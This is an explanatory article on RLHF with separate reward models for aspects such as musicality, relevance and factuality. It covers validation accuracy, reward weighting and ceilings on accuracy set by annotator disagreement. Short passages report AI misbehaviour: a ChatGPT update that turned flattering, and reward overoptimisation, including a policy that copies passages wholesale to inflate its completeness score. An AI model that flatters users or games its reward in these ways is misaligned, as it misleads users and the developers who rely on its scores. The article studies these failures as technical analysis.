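# Separate reward models for subjective aspects of quality: what their validation accuracy shows and what RLHF can do with them

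## What does it mean to train a separate reward model for each aspect?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generative model towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score outputs. The developer then trains the generative model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, to produce outputs that score well.

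Developers usually check a language model's answers with a program when they can, for example by running tests on code it writes. Much of the training of current language models relies on such checks, and RLHF covers the rest. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, reserves RLHF for open-ended quality, where no deterministic check exists. Open-ended quality includes whether a song is musical or a joke is funny.

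In ordinary RLHF, annotators judge which of two outputs is better. Some developers instead ask them to compare outputs on separate aspects of quality, such as relevance, humour or musicality, and train a reward model for each aspect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for Alibaba's song generator, as described in *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*. They chose three aspects that they say weigh heavily on the listening experience: musicality, lyric accuracy (whether the singer sings the words supplied) and prompt alignment (whether the song fits the user's description). For each aspect, they generated songs from a separate set of prompts, collected human preferences between the songs and trained a reward model on those preferences. For video, *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes a "foundational" reward model for structural stability and fit to the prompt, with further models for motion and for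 aesthetics.

### Why split quality up?

Suppose a listener hears two songs and picks the first. Its melody may have been better, or it may have had a worse melody but a singer who got the words right. The recorded preference is the same either way, so a reward model has to learn which aspects mattered from thousands of other preferences whose reasons also went unrecorded. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) object that an overall preference between long answers doesn't show which aspects influenced it. They also cite earlier findings that annotators struggle to compare two texts reliably when each has a different mixture of faults.

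Recovering the reason for an overall preference afterwards is hard. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for music reward models, takes pairs from Music Arena, each labeled with one overall preference, and tries to predict that preference from automatic scores for musicality and for alignment with the prompt. Picking the piece with the higher musicality score matched the listener's choice 73.4% of the time, and picking by alignment matched it 69.7% of the time. A regression on both scores did no better than musicality alone. Musicality may matter more, as *CMI-RewardBench* concludes, but alignment alone came within four points, so the two scores must carry much of the same information. An overall label is therefore poorly suited to separating the two aspects, which a separate question about each would do directly.

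Using separate reward models also changes who decides the trade-offs between aspects. An annotator who gives one overall verdict has to decide how much a good melody makes up for garbled words. With one reward model per aspect, the developer makes that decision by setting explicit weights, and can change them later without paying for new labels.

### From instructions to a validation set

Each chosen aspect needs a definition, because annotators given only the word "musicality" would each have to decide what it means. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential application of RLHF to language models, gives usable definitions for aspects of summary quality. Coverage is how much of the important information in the original post the summary contains, accuracy is the degree to which the post supports the summary's statements, and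 coherence is how easy the summary is to read on its own. The researchers used these aspects to grade finished summaries, but trained their reward model on overall choices. They also trained their annotators, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout, because in an earlier project the annotators had liked summaries that the researchers did not.

The next step is to sample two outputs for the same prompt. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert advises drawing them from the current family of models, because models differ in their tendencies and a reward model is most useful when it has been trained on the kind of output it will later score.

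An annotator then makes a pairwise judgement on each aspect, choosing the output that is better in that respect alone. The first song may be better on musicality but worse on lyric accuracy. The judgement is relative, so two bad songs can still yield a valid label. Some interfaces also record the strength of the preference or allow a tie, though developers commonly reduce the answer to one chosen and one rejected output before training.

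In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues, the team behind the Kling video generator, ran 16,000 prompts through 12 video generators. They arranged the resulting 108,000 videos into 182,000 sets of one prompt and two videos. Professional annotators compared the videos in each set separately on visual quality, motion quality and alignment with the text, choosing "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" for each.

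Before training, the developer sets aside some of the judgements as a validation set. Liu and colleagues reserved 13,000 sets whose prompts appear nowhere in the training data. Splitting by prompt is safer because, if the same prompt appears in both the training and validation data, a reward model can do well on the validation set by memorizing what people liked for that prompt.

The remaining data is used to train the reward models, one per aspect. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the usual way to build one, which is to take a pretrained language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Training typically makes only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. Such a model is a classifier reward model, since it writes no reasoning.

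A single network can also score each aspect separately. Liu and colleagues trained one to give three scores. In the common design, where all the scores come from the same final state, changing only the prompt could change a video's visual-quality score. They fixed this by computing the visual and motion scores at a point in the input before the network has read the prompt.

Not every aspect needs pairwise judgements. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a rival song generator whose musicality reward comes from a model that predicts average listener ratings. Its rewards for genre and lyrics come from general-purpose models, one of them a speech recogniser. But comparisons can capture differences that ratings miss, since two videos that both deserve a 4 out of 5 can still differ visibly side by side. Liu and colleagues collected both comparisons and 1-to-5 ratings from the same annotators,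 and the reward model trained on comparisons was more accurate at every amount of data they tried.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Annotators supply choices, and a reward model has to output scores. The bridge between the two is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a single underlying strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

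$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two songs score 1.2 and 0.4 on musicality, the difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first song 69% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and a point of musicality has no fixed relation to a point of lyric accuracy.

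Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the annotator chose the song that scored 1.2, and $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if the annotator chose the other one. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order. Chen and colleagues use this loss for all three of WanSong's reward models.

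### Validation accuracy

The figure developers most often quote for a reward model is its validation accuracy: the share of held-out pairwise judgements in which the model gives the preferred output the higher score. For $N$ held-out pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Guessing gives 50%.

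Accuracy counts correct orderings and ignores the size of the score difference. A pair with scores 1.2 and 0.4 counts as one success, and so does a pair with scores 0.81 and 0.80. This makes it easier to compare aspects, since their scores don't need a common unit, but it also discards a lot of information. For example, two reward models might each order seven pairs out of ten correctly, always by a margin of 0.1. On the other three pairs, the first model is wrong by 0.1 and the second is wrong by 5. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but their average losses are 0.67 and 1.95, and a policy trained against the second model will encounter a few kinds of bad output that receive enormous scores.

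The same problem appears in real data when annotators rate two videos as tied. Liu and colleagues found that a standard Bradley–Terry model handled clear wins and losses well but often gave tied videos widely different scores. Accuracy on the decided pairs doesn't measure this error. When the researchers switched to a version of the model with an explicit probability for ties, the score differences for tied pairs clustered near zero, while those for decisive pairs stayed large.

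### Training the policy

With the reward models finished, the developer trains the policy $\pi$. Write $r_k$ for the reward model of aspect $k$ and $w_k$ for its weight. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first part is the average weighted sum of the aspect scores, taken over prompts $x$ drawn from the training prompts $D$ and the outputs $y$ that the policy produces for them. Wu and colleagues use a sum of this form, but some of their reward models score each sentence or part of a sentence. A weighted sum is the usual starting point, though there are several other ways to combine aspects.

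OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model's final behaviour to the set of reward signals and their relative weighting. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew that April had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been holding flattery in check. A signal's influence also depends on how widely its scores vary. If lyric-accuracy scores spread over a range ten times as wide as musicality scores, equal weights give lyric accuracy roughly ten times the influence, and neither reward model's validation accuracy would show this.

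The second part of the objective is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert's *Training Overview* explains that a large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one leaves the optimiser freer to increase reward. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output and keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Training that moves the policy too far from those outputs risks overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

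The objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of $\beta$ easier to see:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big).$$

If the reference model produces two outputs equally often and their total rewards differ by 0.8, the ideal policy with $\beta = 1$ produces the higher-scoring one about 2.2 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is roughly 3,000 to 1. The policy therefore depends on the size of reward differences, which validation accuracy doesn't measure.

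Implementations of this template vary. Chen and colleagues first applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and then ReFL, which passes the reward model's gradient back into the generator. They expected DPO to shape a song's overall structure and ReFL to refine its details, and they warn that ReFL is easier to exploit. Some recent recipes also omit the KL penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, notes that the 2026 recipes for the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 do so, and connects the trend to rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to overoptimisation. That reasoning gives little support for omitting the penalty when training on a learned model of musicality. Even so, *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2026) omits it when training a video generator on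 four learned reward models, and limits the size of each update instead.

### What the pipeline leaves open

Chen and colleagues publish neither the validation accuracy of WanSong's reward models nor the number of pairs used to train them. If the accuracy were, hypothetically, 62% for musicality and 85% for lyric accuracy, the lower figure could mean that the reward model was poor, that it had too little data, or that people disagreed about musicality so often that no predictor could do much better. It would also leave open whether RLHF could make songs more musical using a model that misorders 38 pairs in every 100, and how far a developer could optimise for its score before the score rose without the songs improving. Training for one aspect may also make others worse. Xue and colleagues report that emphasising alignment with the text sometimes made their videos look less natural, and that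 too much weight on motion or aesthetics could produce attractive videos that strayed from the prompt.

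## What happened when one language model was trained on three aspect reward models?

Unlike the WanSong team, Wu and colleagues published the labels, the accuracies and the results for a language model they trained on three aspect reward models at once. This early experiment was small. The policy was T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, and the feedback covered about 2,800 prompts, so the scores are not a guide to what current models can do. Researchers still use the public data and reward models to test ways of balancing several aspects, in papers from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) to *Merge and Guide* (2025).

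Each prompt contained an ambiguous factual question and some Wikipedia passages. One question was who the prime minister of Canada was in 1920, which has two right answers because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that year. The model had to write a short paragraph giving the answers and the background a reader would need. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers, then collected feedback on the fine-tuned model's answers to the remaining training questions.

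### The labels

The three aspects were relevance (which also covered repetition and incoherence), factuality and completeness. For relevance and factuality, annotators highlighted the errors in one answer at a time instead of comparing two.

Two annotators seldom highlighted exactly the same words, so Wu and colleagues split each answer at its commas and semicolons and labelled each piece for relevance. They labelled a piece "has error" if it overlapped a highlighted span and "no error" otherwise. They ignored highlights of fewer than five words, which mostly came from annotators being very strict. This gave them 7,379 pieces with errors and 8,059 without.

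Factuality labels applied to whole sentences. A sentence was faulty if the passages contradicted it or didn't support it. Annotators checked facts only in text they hadn't already marked as irrelevant, so the researchers left out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance. This left 1,600 faulty sentences and 3,411 sound ones.

Under this scheme, any text an annotator doesn't highlight counts as free of errors. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a later study that also collected highlights, notes that low overlap between annotators needn't mean disagreement, since people may skip a point they would accept if asked. Wu and colleagues reduced the risk of missed errors by asking annotators to mark every error and by hiring only 15 annotators, chosen from about 70 submissions to a qualification test. Two annotators labelled each of 300 answers. They agreed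 on 83% of pieces for relevance, 92% of sentences for factuality, and 85% of answers for completeness.

Only the completeness model learned from pairs, and a program decided which answer in each pair was better. Annotators had rewritten each answer to fix its faults. The program matched every piece of the rewritten answer to the passage sentence it most resembled, which gave a set $S$ of passage sentences that a complete answer should draw on. It then did the same for four new outputs from the starting model, and scored each output $y$, with its own set $S'$, as

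$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{|S' \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

If the rewritten answer draws on four passage sentences and an output covers three of them, the output scores 0.75. The researchers labeled the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred and discarded ties. Four outputs per prompt make six pairs, so 2,800 prompts could have yielded about 17,000 pairs. 6,821 remained, which suggests that more than half of the possible pairs were ties.

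For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a fourth reward model on 14,981 pairwise judgements of overall quality that the same annotators had made.

### Why the four accuracies don't form a ranking

| Reward model | What it has to decide | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does this piece of a sentence contain an error? | 69.6% | 68.5 |
| Factuality | Does this sentence contain an error? | 77.8% | 67.5 |
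| Completeness | Which of two answers covers more? | 70.9% | n/a |
| Overall preference | Which of two answers is better? | 57.2% | n/a |

F1 combines two rates: the share of flagged items that really contain an error, and the share of real errors that the model flags.

The factuality model's higher accuracy doesn't show that factuality is the easiest aspect to predict. The factuality and relevance models classify single items, and the accuracy that such a classifier can reach without learning anything depends on how common errors are. In the training data, 68% of the sentences were factually sound, so a model that always answered "no error" would score 68% on factuality. It would score 52% on relevance. If the held-out data has a similar mix, the factuality model beats this baseline by about 10 points and the relevance model by about 17. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) retrained these models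 in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, and the lowest accuracy they recorded during training was 64% for factuality and 49% for relevance.

F1 reverses the order again. A model that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 65 on relevance and 48 on factuality, so by this measure the relevance model is barely better than that trivial rule and the factuality model is much better. Both corrections are valid, but they weigh missed errors and false alarms differently.

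Comparing a classifier's accuracy with a pairwise model's is even harder. Suppose a model's scores for sound and faulty pieces follow two bell curves of the same width, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies 70% of a balanced set correctly. The centres of the curves must then be 1.05 standard deviations apart. If the same model has to tell a sound piece from a faulty one in a pair, it will be right with probability $\Phi(1.05/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.77$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. So the relevance model's 69.6% and the completeness model's 70.9% are not as close as they look, and there is no published way to convert one into the other.

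The completeness and overall models' accuracies are on the same scale, since both models choose between two answers. Wu and colleagues think the gap of nearly 14 points supports their view that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous and subjective than looking for one kind of fault. They may well be right, but some of the gap could come from more consistent labels, because a fixed rule produced the completeness labels and people produced the overall ones. All four accuracies are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each model's training settings using its performance on the same held-out prompts.

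Wu and colleagues looked at 20 pieces of text that the relevance model had misjudged, and all of them were background information. The model rarely classed a direct answer as irrelevant, but it had trouble distinguishing relevant background from irrelevant background. The labelling instructions made this nearly impossible to work out from the answer alone, because they told annotators to count background as crucial if a human-written reference answer included it. Annotators could see this reference, but the relevance model received only the question and the answer it was judging.

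The factuality model mostly failed on sentences that heavily paraphrased the passages. More than 80% of the factual errors that annotators found were in direct answers, such as a random name taken from a passage, and the model detected over 80% of these errors.

### What annotators thought of the trained policy

Wu and colleagues then trained the policy on all three reward models. Each piece of a sentence earned +1 if the relevance model passed it and −1 if it didn't, each sentence earned +1 or −1 for factuality in the same way, and the completeness model added a single score $c$ at the end. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the total reward for an answer was

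$$R = 0.3\,(\text{relevant} - \text{irrelevant pieces}) + 0.5\,(\text{sound} - \text{false sentences}) + 0.3\,c.$$

The researchers searched over different weights and chose these because all three scores rose during training. They also trained a second policy from the same starting point, using only the overall-preference model.

The annotators then judged answers to 200 test questions. Both policies made far fewer factual errors than the starting model. The policy with three reward models also gave more complete answers. Annotators found its answer more complete than the starting model's in 23.0% of cases and less complete in 11.5%, with ties in the rest. Compared with the policy trained on overall preference, its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Relevance improved little or not at all, and training on overall preference made it worse, with more irrelevance,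 repetition and incoherence than in the starting model's answers.

This last result is a good argument for separate reward models. An annotator giving an overall verdict can easily forgive some padding in an answer that gets its facts right, so a reward model trained on such verdicts is unlikely to learn to penalise padding much.

Annotators favored the policy with three reward models less strongly when asked which answer was better overall. They chose it in 30.5% of cases and the policy trained on overall preference in 24.5%. *Human-Centered Interactive Information Seeking* (Wu, 2024), a dissertation that also describes the study, reports that this difference is not statistically significant. The policy with three reward models also had only a small lead on completeness, 22.0% to 17.0%, over a policy fine-tuned on human-written answers to every training question. However, those answers took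 about 15 minutes each to write, while the feedback took about six minutes per question.

The two RLHF policies also differed in two ways. One was trained on separate aspects with a reward after every few words, and the other on a single reward for the whole answer. Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that the timing of rewards matters a good deal by itself. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using the same toxicity classifier either once per output or after every sentence. The average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per output, and to 0.081 with a reward per sentence. That experiment had only one aspect, so splitting up quality can't explain the difference. In the question-answering study, some of the separate reward models' advantage over overall preference probably comes from telling the policy where its errors are.

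### Changing one weight

To see how much the weights controlled the result, Wu and colleagues trained two more policies. They kept the weights on factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3, and changed only the weight on relevance. They named the three policies after the length of their answers.

| Policy | Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
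| Short | 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

The relevance and factuality columns give the share of pieces or sentences that the reward model passes, and the completeness column gives the completeness model's average raw score. The policies were trained against these same reward models, so a higher number shows that training raised the score, but not that a reader would notice a difference. Annotators judged only the medium version. The only independent evidence for the short and long versions comes from 30 examples that the researchers read themselves. In 24 of them, they found the expected pattern, with short answers more relevant but less factual and complete, and long answers the most factual and complete.

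The reward formula shows why such a small change had such a large effect. Suppose the factuality model passes a two-piece background sentence but the relevance model flags both pieces. Before counting any gain in completeness, adding the sentence to an answer changes the reward by $0.5 - 2w$, where $w$ is the weight on relevance. That is −0.3 for the short policy, −0.1 for the medium one and +0.1 for the long one, so only the long policy gains reward by including the sentence.

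The short policy scored lower on factuality, even though shorter answers leave less room for mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the relevance model discourages the policy from drawing on the passages. A short answer in the policy's own words is easier to get wrong than a background sentence copied from Wikipedia.

The same tension appeared within a single training run. The factuality score rose throughout. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then began to fall, while completeness fell first and then rose. All three eventually levelled off. Wu and colleagues compare relevance to precision and completeness to recall, which often trade off against each other.

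### Removing one reward model

Wu and colleagues also retrained the policy without one of the three reward models. These scores are for the development questions, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Reward models used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
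| No relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers. Its completeness score nearly tripled, but three-quarters of its pieces now failed on relevance, a clear case of overoptimisation. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written answer and was not used in training, dropped from 44.3 to 38.5. The relevance model had hardly raised relevance above its starting level, but it had kept relevance from collapsing.

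Removing the factuality model had the opposite effect. One question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012. The policy replied that raising the ship cost about $2 billion. This is false, because the passage gives that figure for the entire disaster, including compensation to victims and scrapping the ship. But the reply is short and entirely on topic, so there is nothing for a relevance model to penalize. With all three reward models, the policy described the $2 billion correctly, after two sentences about the ship and the accident.

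### Accuracy and improvement

These gains don't consistently match the reward models' accuracies. The factuality model had the highest accuracy, and factual errors fell sharply. But the relevance and completeness models had nearly the same nominal accuracy, and of those two aspects only completeness improved. The overall-preference model was right only 57.2% of the time, yet training on it greatly reduced factual errors and raised the completeness score on the test questions from −0.053 to 0.101.

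The relevance model was strong enough to change the policy. The relevance score rose from 0.513 to 0.637 when the model's weight was increased by a third, and to 0.716 on the development questions when the factuality model was removed. It stayed flat in the main run because the other two rewards worked against it. Annotators never judged the higher-scoring answers, so it is unknown whether they would have found them more relevant.

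An aspect can also improve without its own reward model. The completeness score rose from 0.065 to 0.123 without a completeness reward model, perhaps because sentences taken from the passages get a higher factuality reward and tend to contain the missing information. So not every gain can be credited to the reward model of the same name. Isolating the effect of a reward model's accuracy would require replacing it with a weaker one for the same aspect and changing nothing else, which Wu and colleagues did not try.

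## What is the highest validation accuracy possible when people disagree?

Wu and colleagues' model of overall preference ordered only 57.2% of held-out pairs correctly, but no reward model can reach 100% on a question that divides people. Suppose 70 listeners in 100 find song A more musical than song B, and the validation set records one listener's choice. Even a perfect model of listeners' tastes will match that choice only 70% of the time. The highest possible accuracy is the average of these limits over all the pairs, and a developer can estimate it from how often annotators agree.

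### From agreement to a ceiling

Take one pair of outputs and let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer A. Two annotators drawn at random agree if both choose A or both choose B, so the agreement rate for the pair is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

A reward model's input includes only the prompt and the outputs, so its prediction is the same for every annotator. If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer output A, the most accurate prediction is the majority's choice, which matches a random annotator's choice with probability $m = \max(p, 1-p)$. For example, if 70% prefer A, predicting A is right 70% of the time. A second annotator would agree with the first only 58% of the time, because the second sometimes holds the minority view.

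This is true of every pair. Since $a = m^2 + (1-m)^2$,

$$m - a = (1-m)(2m-1) \ge 0,$$

because $m$ is never below one half or above one. Averaging over pairs, the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate.

There is also an upper limit. Rearranging the same equation gives $(2m-1)^2 = 2a-1$ for each pair. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their average. So if $M$ is the average of $m$ (the ceiling) and $\bar a$ is the average agreement rate, then $(2M-1)^2 \le 2\bar a - 1$. Putting the two limits together,

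$$\bar a \;\le\; M \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2\bar a-1}}{2}.$$

Where the ceiling falls in this range depends on how disagreement is spread across response pairs. Suppose two annotators agree 75% of the time on average. If annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, the ceiling is 75%. If they split about 85 to 15 on every pair, the agreement rate is still about 75%, but the ceiling is about 85%.

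Cover and Hart proved these inequalities in 1967 for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. With unlimited data, that example is practically identical to the new item, so its label works like a second annotator's label for the same item. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) states both bounds for any number of classes. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) solves for the lowest possible error, and its formula for two classes is the upper limit above.

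The highest possible validation accuracy is at least the rate at which annotators agree, though people often treat the two as equal. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports simulations in which a model can exceed the agreement rate, especially when annotators are noisy and differ in how they judge.

### A worked example

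In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat the rate at which experts agree as a "practical upper bound" on accuracy. They asked 16 experts to choose between long research reports that AI systems had written for the same query. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers then trained a model to write scoring criteria for each query, and a second model scored the reports against those criteria. The preferred report scored higher in 65.68% of test pairs. Lv and colleagues conclude that ambiguous pairs, not the model's limits, cause most of the remaining error.

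By the formula, the ceiling for predicting one expert's choice is between 71.4% and 82.7%. But the test labels are majority votes of at least three experts, and the researchers discarded any pair that still had no majority after a fourth expert had voted. Majority votes are easier to predict because they cancel out some individual quirks. If 80% of experts favour a report, a majority of three will choose it 90% of the time. In general, if the larger camp's share is $m$, a majority of three sides with it with probability $m^2(3-2m)$. If every pair split 82.7 to 17.3, the ceiling would be 92.1%, the highest possible for that agreement rate.

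The model had therefore covered between 37% and 73% of the distance from 50% accuracy to the ceiling. If the true figure is near 73%, ambiguous pairs could well explain most of the remaining error. If it is near 37%, a better model could remove most of that error.

Three votes per pair can't narrow this range. The share of unanimous pairs is $1-3p(1-p)$ on average and the agreement rate is $1-2p(1-p)$ on average, so knowing one gives the other. Collecting five votes on even a few hundred of the pairs would give new information about how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

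Lv and colleagues also report agreement by topic, using Fleiss' kappa. Kappa rescales agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Their experts had to choose one report, and the interface put the reports in random order, so two people choosing blindly would agree about half the time. In that case kappa equals $2\bar a-1$, the quantity under the square root. This makes it easy to convert to agreement rates and ceilings:

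| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Implied agreement rate | Ceiling for one expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75.2% | 75.2% to 85.5% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 73.8% | 73.8% to 84.5% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 68.6% | 68.6% to 80.5% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67.4% | 67.4% to 79.5% |

A model could understand the arts as well as it understands law and still score several points lower on arts reports.

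### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

When several people vote on each pair, the average share of votes that match the majority overstates the highest possible accuracy. In *TASTE* (2026), Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues had five professional designers compare each pair of AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. They put the ceiling at 74.1%, which they describe as a single designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. However, their formula divides the number of votes on the majority side by five, so each designer's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would average 68.8% on this measure.

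The published votes put the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice well below 74.1%. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Two designers agreed 57.6% of the time, so the ceiling can't be above 69.5%. It can't be much below 60.2% either, because the majority vote of the other four designers predicts the fifth's choice that often, counting a tie as half right.

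Zhu and colleagues give another ceiling, 76.7%, for predicting the majority, but it is a rough guide rather than a true limit. It assumes that a perfect model gets every 4–1 and 5–0 pair right and can only guess on the 3–2 pairs. A perfect model can sometimes do better than chance on 3–2 pairs. If 70% of designers favour A and a sample of five splits 3–2, A will have the three votes 70% of the time. A perfect model would also get some 4–1 pairs wrong, because the five designers sampled happened to favour the less popular design.

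The general solution is to predict the label from one set of votes and test the prediction on another. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) does this for emotion labels by splitting each text's annotators at random into two groups. No vote then helps to predict itself, so annotators who chose between two labels at random would score 50%, as they should. The estimated ceiling still tends to be too low, because a small group sometimes favours the less popular label by chance, but it gets closer to the truth as the groups grow.

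Even with this precaution, small panels can make the ceiling look too high, because an ambiguous text seems clear-cut if three people happen to agree about it. Inoshita estimated the ceiling for GoEmotions, a set of online comments with about 3.4 annotators each, grouped into seven emotion categories. The raw votes gave a ceiling of 74.2%, while a method that corrects for small panels gave 60.9%. A standard classifier scored 61.2%, which is 13 points below the first estimate and about equal to the second. The only claim that held under every method was that at least a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

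### Whose disagreement is it?

Listeners could split evenly between two songs for several reasons. Every listener may be unsure and would answer differently next week, half may firmly prefer one style and half another, or everyone may think the songs are equally good but have had to choose one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes look the same in all three cases.

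Asking the same people again separates lasting disagreement from the rest. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the rate at which two different annotators disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the rate at which an annotator contradicts their own earlier answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ measures how much annotators' usual answers differ (it is the variance of their average answers, counting A as +1 and B as −1). If different people disagree on 29% of pairs and individuals contradict themselves on 15%, then 14 points come from lasting differences in taste. To find ties, the form has to let people say that they have no preference.

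In the example, a reward model that gives everyone the same answer has a ceiling between 71% and 82.4%. A model that also takes the person's identity as input could do better, because its ceiling depends on how often people agree with themselves. That rate is 85% in the example, which puts the personalised ceiling between 85% and 91.8%.

The highest possible accuracy also depends on who the annotators are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds substantial disagreement between crowdworkers and screened experts who judged the same pairs. Agreement among experts is therefore a poor guide to how well a model could predict crowdworkers' judgments. Agreement also depends on how annotators are trained. Lv and colleagues admitted experts only after they had matched the researchers' labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. This probably raised agreement, partly by teaching the experts a shared way to settle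 hard cases.

### Do comparisons give steadier labels than ratings?

Asking people for their judgments in a different way would raise the highest possible accuracy if it made their answers more consistent. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

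The experts agreed more in their comparisons than in their ratings. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, but each ranking from comparisons drew on 612 judgements and each ranking from ratings on only 50. For a fairer test, the researchers also converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was then 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. In a related analysis, comparisons helped most with overall quality and artistic conception, and least with coloration, so they may be most useful for the vaguest aspects.

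Some of the advantage could come from familiarity, because the experts had already studied and rated every painting before they compared any. Comparisons are clearly better per answer, but not clearly better per hour, because they took about 108 hours of expert time against 7 for ratings. A developer with a fixed budget could instead collect ratings from many more people. Zhao and colleagues tested how well a few experts could stand in for the whole panel of five. The ranking from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's comparisons, and took about five times as long to collect. A high correlation was easier to reach with three raters, since they made up most of the panel.

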